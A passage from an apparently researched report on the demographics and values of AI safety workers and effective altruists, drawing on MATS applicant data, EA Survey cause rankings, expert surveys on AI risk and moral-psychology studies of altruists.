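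Newer and better figures on gender come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort. MATS says on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so its applicants give some idea of who will be in the field in a few years. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the counts by gender used to calculate the percentages below. They cover four successive cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2026. The final column covers applicants who passed what MATS calls the mentors' bar, which roughly means that a mentor judged them good enough to take on.

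| Cohort | Completed applications | Gave a gender | Women among these | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 | 24% | 30% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 | 27% | 21% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 | 29% | 31% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 1,373 | 31% | 28% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort. Their share of successful applicants varied without a trend, as one would expect with only 12 to 30 women passing each time. Over the four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, so mentors were about equally likely to want a woman or a man. These figures exclude the roughly 41% of applicants who gave no gender. If women became more willing to give theirs over time, that could explain some of the rise in their share of applicants.

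MATS's figures on ethnicity are harder to use, because the groups are small and many applicants in cohort 9.0 left the question blank. Its education figures also need care. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education falls from 28% in cohort 9.0 to 8% in cohort 10.0. But the four education levels previously covered nearly everyone and add up to only 75% in cohort 10.0, so a change in the form or in how MATS coded the answers is a more likely cause than a real drop in doctoral-level applicants. The commentary also describes the share with bachelor's degrees as growing, although the accompanying numbers show a fall from 44% to 35%. Cohort 9.0 is a safer guide, and almost two-thirds of its applicants were at master's or doctoral level.

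MATS takes on policy and governance researchers as well as technical ones, and its gender counts combine the two groups. Some evidence suggests that the gender balance differs between them. Among 719 applicants to MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave a gender, interest in AI governance leaned most towards women, while interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, leaned most towards men. These data cover what applicants wanted to work on, so they don't show how many women hold policy jobs.

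There is even less evidence about activists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This is one reporter's impression of one crowd in a city full of AI engineers. A march in London or a campaign against data centres might draw quite different people.

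### How much of the skew comes from machine learning?

Alignment researchers mostly come from computer science, mathematics and physics, where men are a large majority, so it is fair to compare their gender balance with that of other people in machine learning. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted authors at 21 AI conferences in 2018 and estimated that 18% were women. Business Standard's *AI's missing inclusivity* (2026) reports that women make up under 30% of AI professionals worldwide and 10–15% of the leaders. The estimates of 18% and under 30% differ partly because many AI professionals have jobs that don't involve writing research papers.

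Women made up about 9% of AE Studio's alignment sample, 41 percentage points short of half. If the field recruited men and women in the same proportions as machine learning conference authors, about 18% would be women, still 32 points short of half. The gender imbalance in machine learning would then account for nearly four-fifths of the gap. If the right comparison is AI professionals, 30% of whom are women, the imbalance would account for about half. AE Studio's respondents were more heavily male than either group, but the sample included only a dozen women, so the difference from conference authors could be partly chance.

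Women made up 31% of the latest MATS applicants and 28% of those who passed, which is about their share of the AI workforce at large and more than their share of conference authors in 2018. This conflicts with AE Studio's results, possibly because MATS includes policy work, draws applicants who are newer to the field, and recruits well beyond LessWrong. The field may also have changed in two years. Most likely, technical alignment research in 2024 was somewhat more male than machine learning, and the people now trying to enter AI safety are no more male than AI professionals generally.

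The technical labour pool can't fully explain the gender imbalance, however. Men also outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed, who did no technical alignment work.

### Why women join or leave

Mentors at MATS favoured men and women about equally, so most of the gender imbalance there must arise before anyone reviews an application, when people choose a degree, hear about the field and decide whether they would fit in. Connections may matter both then and during selection. In a wider analysis of selection, MATS (2026) found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more closely associated with admission than any other type of reference. People who know insiders thus have an advantage, which could help keep the field mostly male, though an insider's reference may also just be a sign of relevant experience.

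Much less is known about why people leave. The EA Survey gave no consistent sign that women leave the movement faster than men, but nobody seems to have tracked people who work on AI safety in the same way. On 25 October 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) asked for reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination in the field. Frances Lorenz, who runs events at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, made the appeal with Sarah Gokhale of Coefficient Giving and a doctoral student who gives only her first name, Geetha. All three were acting in a personal capacity. They had heard many first-hand accounts of missing or ineffective complaints procedures. Lorenz also writes that she was sexually harassed at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that the Centre mishandled the case before it ended in a settlement. Gokhale says that she left the Centre over its handling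 of the matter, and that she now witnesses harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week.

The organisers collect reports in confidential calls. They accept first-hand accounts, and second-hand ones if the caller witnessed the incident or has evidence of it. Callers must identify themselves to the person they speak to. The organisers hope to use these reports to persuade the field's main funders to demand minimum standards from the organisations they support.

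Reports gathered this way can establish that particular incidents happened, and a collection of them can expose the same failure at several employers. They can't show how common harassment is, because an appeal for incidents reaches people with something to report and doesn't count those without. Some victims will also stay silent, because a few details may be enough to identify them in a field of a thousand or so people. The total could therefore make harassment seem either more or less common than it is. The reports also can't show how many women left because of harassment, or whether the problem is worse in AI safety than in the rest of the technology industry. Finding out would require asking the same questions of a broad sample of men and women in AI safety and in the rest of the industry, including people who have since quit.

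### How many of them are effective altruists?

Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of AI safety workers whether they consider themselves effective altruists. AE Studio grouped its respondents by the work they did, so it put alignment researchers who were also committed effective altruists in the alignment sample. Transformer's reporter describes the two groups as distinct but deeply entangled, and notes that many of the field's best-known figures still speak at EA conferences. But speakers there don't necessarily share the audience's moral outlook.

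Surveys of prominent people in AI safety tend to go through EA organisations, which makes them a poor guide to the field as a whole. Justen, Base and Li all worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) when they asked 19 AI safety experts how the field and EA should relate. They warned readers to take the results as the opinions of experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA employees". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 people gave before a summit CEA ran in February 2026. One commenter complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with EA-like views, and guessed that this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that this was a fair description of an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter said that such a survey would under-represent people around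 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, those who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic.

The share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists can be estimated very roughly from figures already given. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 600 respondents mainly did good through full-time work on an important problem. If the survey reached 40% of all such effective altruists, there would be about 1,500. If a quarter of them worked on AI safety, they would make up about a third of the 1,100 workers in the 2025 count, and if half did, about two-thirds. Any organisations missing from that count would lower both fractions.

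Effective altruists probably make up a shrinking share of the people working on AI safety, at least in research. Dedicated AI safety organisations or their funders backed five of nine safety papers accepted at a set of academic venues in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the other authors presumably came to the subject through ordinary computer science. Some may also be effective altruists, but their employers and funders are not evidence of it.

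## What separates those who put AI risk first from other effective altruists?

Many effective altruists put AI risk first, but they don't form a separate camp. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 respondents rated how much priority each cause should have, on a five-point scale from no resources to "top priority". They could give several causes the highest rating.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
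|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Climate change | – | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risks and global health had nearly the same average rating, just under "near-top priority". If 70% of respondents put AI in the top two grades and 70% put global health there, at least 40% must have put both there. So most people who rate AI highly also rate global health highly.

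Effective altruists look more divided when only their top-rated causes are counted. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, sorted some 3,000 respondents from the 2022 round by the causes each had rated highest. They labelled AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks "longtermist", and global poverty and mental health "neartermist". About 38% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21% only to neartermist ones, 26% to causes in both groups, and 16% to causes in neither. One reader objected that someone can work on AI or pandemics purely to protect people alive today. Moss agreed that motives vary, but kept the labels because people who support one cause in a group tend to support the others.

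AI has caught up with global health only recently. Global health led clearly in 2015 and was still significantly ahead of every other cause in 2020. AI's ratings have risen steadily, and since 2022 only AI and animal welfare have gained. Part of AI's earlier rise may reflect who answered, because highly engaged people, who rate AI higher, grew from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But Moss found that AI also gained among less engaged people over those years, so the change in respondents can't explain the whole rise.

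Rethink Priorities also asked how respondents would divide the movement's resources. Ballan gives the 2024 averages as 36.6% for near-term human causes, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for near-term animal causes and 10.0% for everything else. (They add up to more than 100% because some people left categories blank.) The 61% and 35% in Singer's column match these averages if the two near-term categories are combined, so they are shares of an imagined budget, not of effective altruists.

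The 2024 question grouped AI with other catastrophic risks, but a supplementary survey a year earlier used narrower categories. On average, its roughly 600 respondents gave 29.7% of the money to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks and 5.1% to wild animals. Elsey and Moss estimate that roughly half of members would give global health their largest or joint-largest share, while 37% would do so for AI. So global health leads AI when people have to trade causes off against each other, even though the two are rated equally.

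### Engagement matters most

Highly engaged respondents to the 2024 survey would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. The two groups differed even more in their favourite causes. In the 2022 data, 47% of the highly engaged favoured only a longtermist cause and 13% only a neartermist one, compared with 26% and 31% of the less engaged.

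The survey over-represents highly engaged people, so the near-tie in resources is probably misleading. At the response rates in the earlier example (40% and 10%), the corrected averages would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 42% for near-term human ones. Any plausible correction would move the result in the same direction.

Engaged people also differ from others in age, sex and other traits, any of which might explain the gap. The analysts used multiple regression, which estimates how much each trait matters while holding the others constant. They ran it on both rounds, and the results differed.

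| Trait | 2022: preference for longtermist over neartermist causes | 2024: division of resources |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | much stronger | more to longtermist causes, much less to near-term human ones |
| Being a man | stronger | marginally more to longtermist causes |
| Being White | slightly stronger | no substantial difference |
| Being older | weaker | no substantial difference |
| Being a student | little difference | marginally less to near-term human causes |
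| Living in the US | slightly lower ratings of longtermist causes | left out |

Engagement is the only trait with a large effect in both years. The analysts left US residence out in 2024 because its apparent effect came from a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines. Americans answered much like people in most other countries on the causes the analysts examined.

The gender gap comes partly from differences in enthusiasm for other causes, and less from doubts about AI. In 2024, women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did. Among highly engaged respondents in 2020, men and others supported longtermist causes about equally, but men gave less support to neartermist ones. A commenter on the 2022 results suspected that privileged people find future suffering easier to think about because they are far from present suffering.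 That would fit the 2022 findings on men and White respondents, but it fits the 2024 results less well. The explanation also concerns hardship in respondents' own lives, which nobody asked them about.

"Engagement" is an imperfect measure of dedication, because its highest level describes people with roles inside the movement. Someone who runs malaria programmes for a health ministry, or who earns a high salary and gives half of it away, may be very dedicated and still report a low level. Another commenter argued that this makes supporters of global health look less engaged than they are. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but replied that the pattern also appears with other measures. For example, people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge favour longtermist causes more than those who haven't. Anyone can take the pledge, whatever their work, so this is fairly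 good evidence that the pattern isn't just due to who holds which job.

### Do their values differ?

In 2022 Rethink Priorities began asking respondents whether they agreed with some ideas that might explain their priorities.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact projects | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good | 46% | 37% |
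| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I may achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most expected future value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings | 27% | 43% |
| EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

People who accept one of the first four statements tend to accept the others, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Accepting any of the four is associated with rating AI higher and global poverty and climate change lower. The statements are much more weakly related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, so they distinguish supporters of AI work in particular, not everyone who worries about catastrophes. The 2024 results were similar, with moderate positive correlations between the four statements and AI ratings. Respondents who rated AI highly were also less willing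 to defer to mainstream experts.

Moss gives the clearest figure for the strength of the link. In the 2022 data, agreement with the longtermist statement correlated at 0.457 with how far people preferred longtermist causes to neartermist ones. That is strong for a single survey question, but agreement still accounts for only about 21% of the variation in preferences (0.457 squared). If the answers followed bell curves, someone in the more longtermist half of the sample would have about a 65% chance of also being in the half that leans more towards longtermist causes, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A single question measures people's views imprecisely, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger.

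Many supporters of AI work are not convinced longtermists. About 70% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2024, but only 46% had agreed with the longtermist statement in 2022, and average agreement has since slipped a little. Even if everyone who agreed also rated AI highly, about 24% of the sample would rate AI highly without agreeing, which is at least a third of AI's supporters. Some of them may still care a good deal about the far future but not consider it the *most* important consideration, as the statement requires. Others may expect a catastrophe soon enough to kill people they know.

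It's also hard to say which of the ideas are moral. Longtermism is mostly a view about what matters. The statement on digital minds combines a moral judgement with guesses about whether machines could have experiences and how many such machines there will be. Someone who thinks machine sentience is quite possible could still reject the statement. Risk neutrality is a way of choosing between uncertain outcomes, rather than a moral value or a belief about AI. Suppose one project will certainly save 90 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 10,000. The second saves 100 lives on average, so a risk-neutral person picks it. Someone else may value every life equally and still prefer the certain 90.

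Agreement with the statement on low-probability projects predicted people's preferences about as well as agreement with longtermism did. Moss thinks the divide has more to do with what evidence people trust than with how much they care about the future. He reached a similar view about the general public from unpublished Rethink Priorities research, in which doubts about whether anyone can influence the far future mattered more than indifference to future generations. His reading is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because some people accept long odds after examining their attitude to risk, while others accept them because they have already decided that AI matters and work on it happens to have long odds.

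### Which came first?

A correlation between values and concern about AI could arise in several ways. Someone may care about future people and conclude that AI matters most. Someone else may take a job in AI safety and later adopt the philosophy that justifies it. The community may teach newcomers both the values and the concern through the same podcasts, courses and colleagues. Or people who reject both may leave, so that the correlation appears among those who remain even though nobody changed their mind.

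Highly engaged people are more likely to hold all four ideas and to rate AI highly, but a simple split by engagement can't produce a correlation of 0.46. Suppose half the members are highly engaged, and 60% of them are longtermists and 60% put AI first, while both figures are 30% in the other half. If the two views are unconnected within each half, 50% of all longtermists would put AI first, compared with 41% of everyone else. That is a correlation of only about 0.09, even though the assumed gaps between engaged and less engaged people are larger than the actual gap in favourites in the 2022 data. The community could still teach both views in ways that a question about engagement doesn't measure.

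Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. Good arguments and the influence of admired friends would explain these changes equally well, but the changes are harder to reconcile with the idea that people join because they already worry about AI. Similarly, most respondents to the supplementary survey of 2023–24 said that EA's general principles had attracted them more than any particular cause, and 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had not been much involved in the causes that interested them most at the time.

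In the 2020 survey, engagement predicted people's priorities better than years in the movement did, and the link with engagement held even among people who had joined in the same year. This suggests that members don't simply absorb concern about AI over time. Either deeper involvement changes people, or those who already agree with the movement's direction get more deeply involved. Departures also play some part. In the 2019 survey, differences over causes were the second most common reason people gave for their reduced interest in EA. Rethink Charity warned readers not to infer too much from the link between involvement and priorities.

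Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning people when they first hear of EA and again some years later, whether or not they stay. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Why AE Studio found the opposite

AE Studio's early 2024 survey of about 250 effective altruists seems to contradict all this. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and work on effective giving as more promising than AI risk. About 30% thought EA's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, while 35% did not. Only about 25% wanted such causes to be the movement's main focus.

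The sample left out technical alignment researchers, who are some of the strongest supporters of prioritizing AI risk, but this can't have changed the result much. AI risk scored an average of 3.84 out of 5. If one in ten effective altruists worked on technical alignment and all of them gave AI risk the maximum score, including them would raise the average only to about 3.96.

The wording probably made a bigger difference. AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, while Rethink Priorities asks how much priority it should have. Respondents can call every cause very promising without rating AI any lower, and "promising" may also suggest room to grow. AI's score of 3.84 is close to its average of just under 4 in the 2024 EA Survey, though the scales aren't equivalent, so the comparison is rough. AE Studio's respondents rated some other causes higher than AI, but nothing in the results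 suggests that effective altruists think little of work on AI.

AE Studio attributed the difference to its respondents' high engagement. Moss replied that in his data, the more than 500 employees of EA organisations and the roughly 800 people doing direct work put AI and biosecurity first. A very engaged sample should therefore have rated AI above other causes, unless the invitation attracted supporters of animal welfare and global health. Rethink Priorities had far more respondents and asked directly about priorities, so its ranking is the better guide. AE Studio conceded that it would trust that ranking over its own when deciding what to do.

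Respondents to AE Studio's survey clearly overestimated how highly the EA community rates AI risk. They predicted that the community's average rating would be 4.43, well above the 3.84 average of their own ratings. The survey excluded alignment researchers, who are part of the community, and this may explain some of the gap. But to raise the true average to 4.43, about half of all effective altruists would have to be technical alignment researchers who gave AI risk the maximum rating.

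They may have mistaken the views of the most prominent members for those of the whole community. Elsey and Moss compared the supplementary survey with a 2019 poll of EA leaders and found that the leaders would have given AI a larger share of resources, and global health a smaller one, than ordinary members would. One commenter added that the organisers of the event where the leaders were polled had seldom invited people who promote global health. A member who mostly hears from leaders will think AI is more popular than it is, and may keep quiet about preferring malaria nets because they believe hardly anyone agrees.

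### Worried and unworried experts outside EA

Most AI experts have no connection with effective altruism, and they too disagree about the dangers of AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

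The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted technical researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

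| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
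| Some AIs may be moral patients with their own welfare | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The largest disagreements are about what AI will do and when. Someone who expects an off switch to work has little reason to fear AI, whatever their moral theory. But Field drew the survey's statements from objections to AI safety raised in 42 interviews with AI experts, and most of these objections were factual. Nobody asked the experts whether future people count as much as present ones, or whether only outcomes matter. The survey hardly covered values, so its results can't rule out that values also separate the two groups.

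The safety researchers also scored a full point higher than the academics on the one statement with clear moral content, which was about the welfare of AIs, although Field says that support for it was similar across the groups. That gap could partly be chance, because the safety researchers' averages probably come from just seven people. Each average is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example). An average of seven answers as varied as these can easily be off by half a point. The gaps of more than one and a half points on the off switch and on overstated risks are more reliable.

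Field's explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% thought that people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23% of the experts knew the term that well, so the 15% is three or four people. Knowing more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which is about 5% of the variation. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have led to their knowledge.

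Field ran a small test of this within the survey, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Views barely changed, and they changed by similar amounts whichever text people read. A few pages are unlikely to change a professional's settled opinion, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that explaining the arguments would persuade sceptics. The answers also predate the past year's advances in AI, which may have changed some minds about how far away AGI is.

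*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many prominent AI researchers. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and classify these as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The models then identified root disagreements between the two sides, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. On average, 40.1% of these were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and only 11.1% about values.

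The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the danger from AI is manageable and Yampolskiy thinks it is unsolvable. They disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make moral disagreements look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, and they note that a months-long forecasting project with experts from both sides reached a similar conclusion. Their method also found more conflict over values in a debate about AI companions, as one would expect, with values accounting for a third of all disagreements. The more serious problem with applying the finding to effective altruists is that nearly everyone calls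 extinction unacceptable. A longtermist who counts trillions of future lives and a person who counts only the living will agree on that but may want to spend very different sums on preventing it.

Whether a disagreement is moral also depends on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, found that disputes over who is most exposed to AI's risks were largely factual, while disputes over who should be held responsible were largely about values. Effective altruists can disagree about how much priority AI should have for either kind of reason. Two of them might each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% but donate only to malaria charities, one because she doubts that another safety researcher would make any difference, and the other because he doesn't think people who may never be born have any claim on us.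 Only the second has a moral disagreement with those who put AI first, but both could give AI the same rating in the EA Survey.

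## How do their moral values compare with other people's?

To find out whether effective altruists' values are unusual, researchers have to ask people outside the movement the same questions. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, questioned 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public ("controls"). The organ donors make the study much more useful for testing the charge of rigidity, because they too have given up something for people they may never meet, but no philosophy defines them as a group. A value they share with effective altruists may simply come with caring about strangers, while one that only effective altruists hold probably has more to do with the movement.

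The researchers recruited effective altruists through the EA Forum, the Slack workspace of Giving What We Can, Peter Singer's Twitter account and similar channels, and paid them $15 each. They did not select anyone for concern about AI. The organ donors came from a research database. All had given a kidney, and eight had also given part of their liver or bone marrow. The controls came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The charity amounts in the table are self-reported and come from a companion paper on the same people, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026).

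| | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 119 | 65 | 176 |
| Men | 66% | 34% | 55% |
| Average age | 32 | 53 | 37 |
| Living in the US | 39% | 94% | 59% |
| Share of income given to charity | 15.6% | 10.5% | 3.7% |

These effective altruists were similar in age and sex to the respondents to the EA Survey. But 18% of them lived in Africa, while only about 7% of the survey's respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, so the two studies seem to have reached somewhat different people. Law and colleagues discarded 87 of the 206 questionnaires that effective altruists completed, because people had failed attention checks or shared an internet address with someone else, but only one of 66 from the organ donors. Some careless or fake respondents may remain among the 119 effective altruists they kept.

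The researchers chose controls who resembled the two groups of altruists in nationality, sex and age, but did not match the groups on politics or religion. The controls also had less education on average than the effective altruists. Some of the differences below could therefore appear between any secular, left-leaning group of graduates and the public.

### Strangers, family and animals

Psychologists used to measure utilitarian thinking mainly with dilemmas about killing one person to save several, which told them little about its altruistic side. In *Beyond sacrificial harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures altruism and willingness to cause harm for the greater good separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their ratings are averaged for each side.

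Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence. One is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that help people effectively. Another is that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them. The other three are that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, that you must sacrifice your own leg if nothing else will save another person's life, and that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm.

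Both groups of altruists agreed with these statements more than the controls did, and effective altruists agreed the most. This is partly to be expected, because someone who saw nothing wrong in keeping spare money would have less reason to join the movement. More surprisingly, effective altruists scored above the organ donors, who had done what the kidney statement describes. This may be because agreeing with that statement means thinking people should feel *obliged* to give a kidney, and a donor may well regard the act as good but optional. The scale measures how demanding people think morality is as well as how impartial they are. High scores among effective altruists are therefore some evidence for the demanding outlook that The New Republic's writer attacked, in which doing less than the best is wrong.

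Law and colleagues used the Moral Expansiveness Scale, developed by the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues, to measure who people think counts morally. People sort 30 beings and things into four zones, from an inner circle that deserves the most moral concern to an outermost zone that deserves none. The list includes a family member, a foreigner, a murderer, a chicken and a coral reef.

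Effective altruists and organ donors both showed more concern than controls for every category of human being beyond friends and family, including stigmatised people, outsiders and villains. They also showed more concern for highly sentient animals. Effective altruists extended this concern to less sentient animals, but neither group differed notably from controls in concern for plants or natural environments. Effective altruists showed less concern for friends and family than organ donors or controls, who were about the same.

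The memo that accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" thus greatly exaggerated a real difference. Respondents place each being on the scale but never have to choose between two of them. If someone moves a friend from the innermost circle to the next one out, and a chicken from the outside to the outer edge, the gap between them shrinks from three zones to one, but the friend is still closer to the centre. Law and colleagues don't report that effective altruists rank any animal above their families. People who believe in equal concern can move towards it by bringing strangers inwards or moving relatives outwards, and effective altruists seem to have done some of both.

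Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who studies effective altruism, had earlier developed two scales with colleagues to find people likely to be drawn to the movement. On the "expansive altruism" scale, people answer questions such as whether they would make significant sacrifices for people they will never meet. On the "effectiveness-focus" scale, they answer questions such as whether it is right not to help one person in order to help more people. Both scales run from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

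| Group | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness focus | Scored 4 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 effective altruists | 5.6 | 6.0 | 95% |
| About 250 paid online workers | 4.4 | 4.4 | 49% |
| 96 students at New York University | 4.1 | 4.3 | 39% |

These averages show that effective altruists agree with both ideas, rather than just rejecting them less firmly than other people do. Neither idea is foreign to the public, since about half the online workers scored at least 4 on both. Effective altruists stand out for how strongly they agree, especially about effectiveness.

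Law and colleagues used the same two scales and found smaller gaps. Their effective altruists scored 0.94 standard deviations above controls on expansive altruism and 1.06 above them on effectiveness focus, compared with about 1.2 and 1.7 in Caviola's figures. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Law's sample may have included less committed members or more careless answers. The organ donors scored above controls on expansive altruism but 0.43 standard deviations below them on effectiveness focus. People can evidently care a great deal about strangers without wanting to compare how much good different acts of kindness do.

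### Loyalty, fairness and authority

The other two questionnaires cover more of ordinary morality. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory, associated with the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, that moral judgements rest on several separate concerns. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, by the anthropologist Oliver Curry and colleagues, measures seven values that may have evolved because they help people cooperate. The table paraphrases one typical statement for each value and shows how effective altruists compared with controls in Law's study.

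| Value | Typical statement | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral foundations** | | |
| Care | Compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue | no difference |
| Fairness | Justice is the most important requirement for a society | lower |
| Loyalty | I am proud of my country's history | lower |
| Authority | All children need to learn respect for authority | lower |
| Purity | People should not do disgusting things, even if they harm no one | lower |
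| **Cooperation** | | |
| Family loyalty | You should always be loyal to your family | lower |
| Group loyalty | People have an obligation to help members of their community | no difference |
| Reciprocity | You should help those who have helped you | lower |
| Heroism | Courage in adversity is the most admirable trait | lower |
| Deference | People should always defer to their superiors | lower |
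| Fairness | Everyone should be treated the same | lower |
| Property | Stealing food is wrong even if you are starving | lower |

Effective altruists scored lower on ten of the twelve values, roughly as one would expect if concern for wellbeing had displaced other moral concerns. A utilitarian's only reason to obey superiors or repay favours is that these habits usually make people better off. The newsletter Dossier accused effective altruists of putting duties to family, God and country second, and they did score lower on family loyalty, on purity (the foundation closest to religious morality) and on the loyalty foundation, which includes patriotism.

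Politics and religion could explain a good part of this. Haidt and Graham argued that liberals put less weight than conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. Most effective altruists are left-leaning and not religious, so they would probably score low on these three even if they had never read any utilitarian philosophy. Comparing them with secular, left-leaning graduates uninterested in effective altruism would show how much of the gap politics and religion don't explain. Politics is a less obvious explanation for the lower scores on reciprocity and heroism.

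The wording of the statements can also lower scores. Agreeing with several of them means accepting that one should *always* do something, or that some virtue is the *most* important. Someone who loves their family but can imagine circumstances in which loyalty would be wrong should disagree that one must always be loyal. Low scores can therefore come from seeing exceptions to ordinary rules. This is the opposite of rigidity in the everyday sense, though someone who sees such exceptions may still be rigid about maximising.

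Law and colleagues predicted that both groups of altruists would score higher than controls on fairness. Both scored lower on the Moral Foundations measure of it, and effective altruists also scored lower on the other measure. The researchers suspect a fault in the questionnaires, which mix equal treatment with reward according to contribution. Someone who gives to whoever needs help most, regardless of merit, may value only equal treatment. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after their prediction had failed. A newer questionnaire that separates the two ideas could test it.

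The researchers had also expected altruists to score higher on care, but found no difference. Nearly everyone approves of compassion, which leaves little room to score higher. On the standard version of the questionnaire, people also score higher on care if they agree that it can never be right to kill a human being, so a very compassionate person who would kill one person to save many would lose points. Similar scores on care may therefore hide differences in what people think compassion requires.

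The organ donors held more conventional moral values than the effective altruists did. They scored lower than controls on the foundations of loyalty and fairness, but about the same on authority, reciprocity, deference, heroism and property. On group loyalty, they scored higher than both other groups. People can therefore make large sacrifices for strangers without giving up the usual obligations. The effective altruists' lower scores on reciprocity and property presumably come from their philosophy, or from the kind of person it attracts, rather than from altruism itself.

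Law and colleagues were surprised that, in all three groups, people who valued group loyalty more also tended to be more drawn to expansive altruism, since psychologists usually treat loyalty as a barrier to helping outsiders. They suggest that some people may see humanity, or all sentient beings, as their group. The group loyalty questions are largely about helping one's community and being useful to society, so a simpler explanation may be that people who think we ought to help others tend to agree with them, whoever the others are. The results for family loyalty were closer to what the theory predicts. Effective altruists who valued it more were less attracted to expansive altruism and effectiveness, and less likely to choose the more effective charity in an experiment.

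### Harming some people to help more

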